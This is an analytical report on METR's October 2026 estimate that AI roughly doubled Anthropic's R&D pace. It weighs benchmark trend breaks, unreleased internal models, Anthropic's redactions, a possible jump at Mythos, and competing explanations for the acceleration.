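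Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for why the acceleration estimate is lower for all developers (1.4) than for Anthropic (1.9). Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. The first explanation would mean that 1.9 overestimates Anthropic's acceleration, but the second would not necessarily mean that.

### What the unreleased models add

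METR had scores for models that Anthropic has never released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Their training runs ended in July, August to September, and September to October 2026, respectively. A fourth unreleased model dates from 2022.

Infobae reports that METR explains its estimate is higher than the Haiku card's 1.7 because it includes these newer models. The newer models also help distinguish a change in slope from a single jump, because only a change in slope predicts that several models in a row will be further and further above the old trend.

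Three extra models may still add less information than three independent ones would. dprkay (2026) noticed in *dprkay's Shortform* that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 share dates with public models on METR's chart, and takes this to mean that each pair comes from the same initial training run. The unreleased versions score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher than their public counterparts, about three weeks of progress at the recent pace. If dprkay is right, an error in one model's score probably recurs in its partner's, and the slope is less certain than it would be if all the points were independent.

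An analyst also needs to use the same kind of date for models on both sides of the break. For an unreleased model, METR could use the day most Anthropic employees gained access. At the pace of 29 points a year that dprkay reads from METR's chart, the recent models would appear about 5 points too high relative to the trend if they were dated two months earlier in their release process than the old ones.

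No outside series is yet available to confirm the internal part of the estimate. In METR's update later that November, Kinniment and colleagues evaluated only public models. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's scores for them.

### The redactions

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose where its conclusions depended on redacted material, but not what the material showed.

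Readers can therefore check the AECI figure more fully than the overall judgment of "about twice". Others can redraw the trend lines from the published AECI chart, as dprkay did, but the overall judgment rests partly on evidence that only METR and Anthropic can examine. METR acknowledges that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even an expert with access to it might not reach a firm conclusion.

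Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He also said Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis within weeks.

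An earlier Anthropic document shows how much wording can matter near a threshold. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called an overall factor above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

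The figures 1.97 and 2 are statistically indistinguishable, but they mattered because Anthropic's safety policy attaches consequences to the pace of research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A rule that depends on an estimate this uncertain should specify what happens when the interval includes the threshold.

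### A jump at Mythos

Claude Mythos Preview scored far above earlier Claude models. From public scores alone, this could look like a one-off jump. Mythos may also have been larger than the earlier Opus models, and a gain from increased size may not recur at the next release.

dprkay redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos and a new slope after it. The later slope was 1.63 times the earlier one, and 1.69 times if the new slope began ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview. Both figures are lower than METR's 1.9 but inside its interval. A jump can therefore explain part of the apparent acceleration without removing it. This was an informal exercise with no margins of error, and several of the refits left out some of the models.

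The slope also depends on the choice of model family. dprkay's recent trend rises by 34.8 points a year without the Mythos models, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos line. Those rates can't both last, because the Opus models would soon overtake the larger Mythos models. dprkay suggests that the Opus models were catching up by learning from Mythos. A slope fitted during that catch-up would overstate the long-run pace.

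METR also considered a one-off jump. Brinsa reports that the newer unreleased models made METR see a lasting change as more plausible. In the worked example above, it takes about four releases to tell a jump apart from a doubling in pace from 15 to 30 points a year. Three recent internal models are close to that minimum, though two of them may be near-copies of public ones.

### A slow baseline

A slope ratio can rise because the recent pace is high or the earlier pace was low. METR lists an unusually slow period for Anthropic from 2023 to 2025 as one reason its estimate might be too high. If the recent pace is 29 points a year, a ratio of 1.9 implies an earlier pace of about 15. If Anthropic's normal pace were 20, the ratio of the recent pace to the normal one would be only 1.45.

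nostalgebraist notes that Anthropic's pace of 15 before its break was slightly higher than OpenAI's pace before 2024. Anthropic's baseline was therefore normal by that standard, and slow only compared with OpenAI's pace after 2024, which Anthropic did not match until late 2025. Anthropic's progress sped up on either comparison, but part of the speedup may have been Anthropic catching up with a change that had already happened elsewhere.

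### Well-specified tasks and real work

The AECI covers tasks that a program or another language model can grade. Reinforcement learning also favours such tasks, so a speed-up would be most likely to appear on them. Chan and Huamani report METR's caution that the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks that are harder to define.

Naam presents evidence that AI is falling behind benchmark extrapolations on real work, at Google as well as OpenAI. This is a serious objection to treating a benchmark slope as the growth of practical ability. It doesn't directly contradict METR's main estimate, because Naam uses little or no Anthropic data and METR limited its conclusion to well-specified tasks. AI's progress on real work could also have sped up while falling further behind a steep extrapolation. A direct test would compare the pace of progress on the same kind of real work before and after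 October 2025.

The index can also miss progress. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* says that Model 2 was only 1.5 AECI points ahead in August, about a month's progress. But Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview. thezvi guesses that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and gave it fewer general skills, which would lower its score on a broad index. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the report's opening, includes METR's warning that AECI growth has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

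Revenue is measured outside the laboratory, but it is also hard to interpret. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's revenue grew at an annualized rate of 81 times in the first quarter of 2026. Some of that growth came from taking customers from rivals, which can't continue once Anthropic has most of the market. Todd therefore looked to growth over the following months to show whether the whole industry had sped up.

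### From acceleration to cause

A breakpoint test can show that a slope changed, but not why. METR assessed the cause separately. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but called this substantially uncertain. On a simple reading, if the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI added 0.8, and the pace without AI would have been 1.2.

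The timing is evidence against AI being the only cause. The faster slope begins in October 2025, before Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November and well before Mythos. Anthropic's staff could have used Opus 4.5 earlier than the public, but dprkay expects a fairly long delay between access to a better model and visible gains in the next one, because training takes time and researchers have to learn how to use the model. METR also thinks that factors other than AI played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since.

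Staff reports of higher productivity are weaker evidence of a speed-up than they appear. In informal polls in October, Anthropic employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Brinsa points out that faster individual work does not make the whole company progress 12 times as fast, since an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for a training run. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the largest factor in the speed-up.

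nostalgebraist proposes a different cause. OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up roughly twofold, once, at different times. Few people credited coding assistants for OpenAI's change in 2024, when those tools were much weaker. The later change at Anthropic might then be the same shift to large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, arriving a year late.

If the shift to reasoning explains both breaks, both developers' slopes should stay roughly constant unless a new technique appears. If AI assistance is the main cause, OpenAI should show a second break, because its researchers also use capable coding models and its baseline already includes the speed-up from reasoning. Based on the worked example, it would take about eight months of releases to distinguish a second doubling at OpenAI from a jump.
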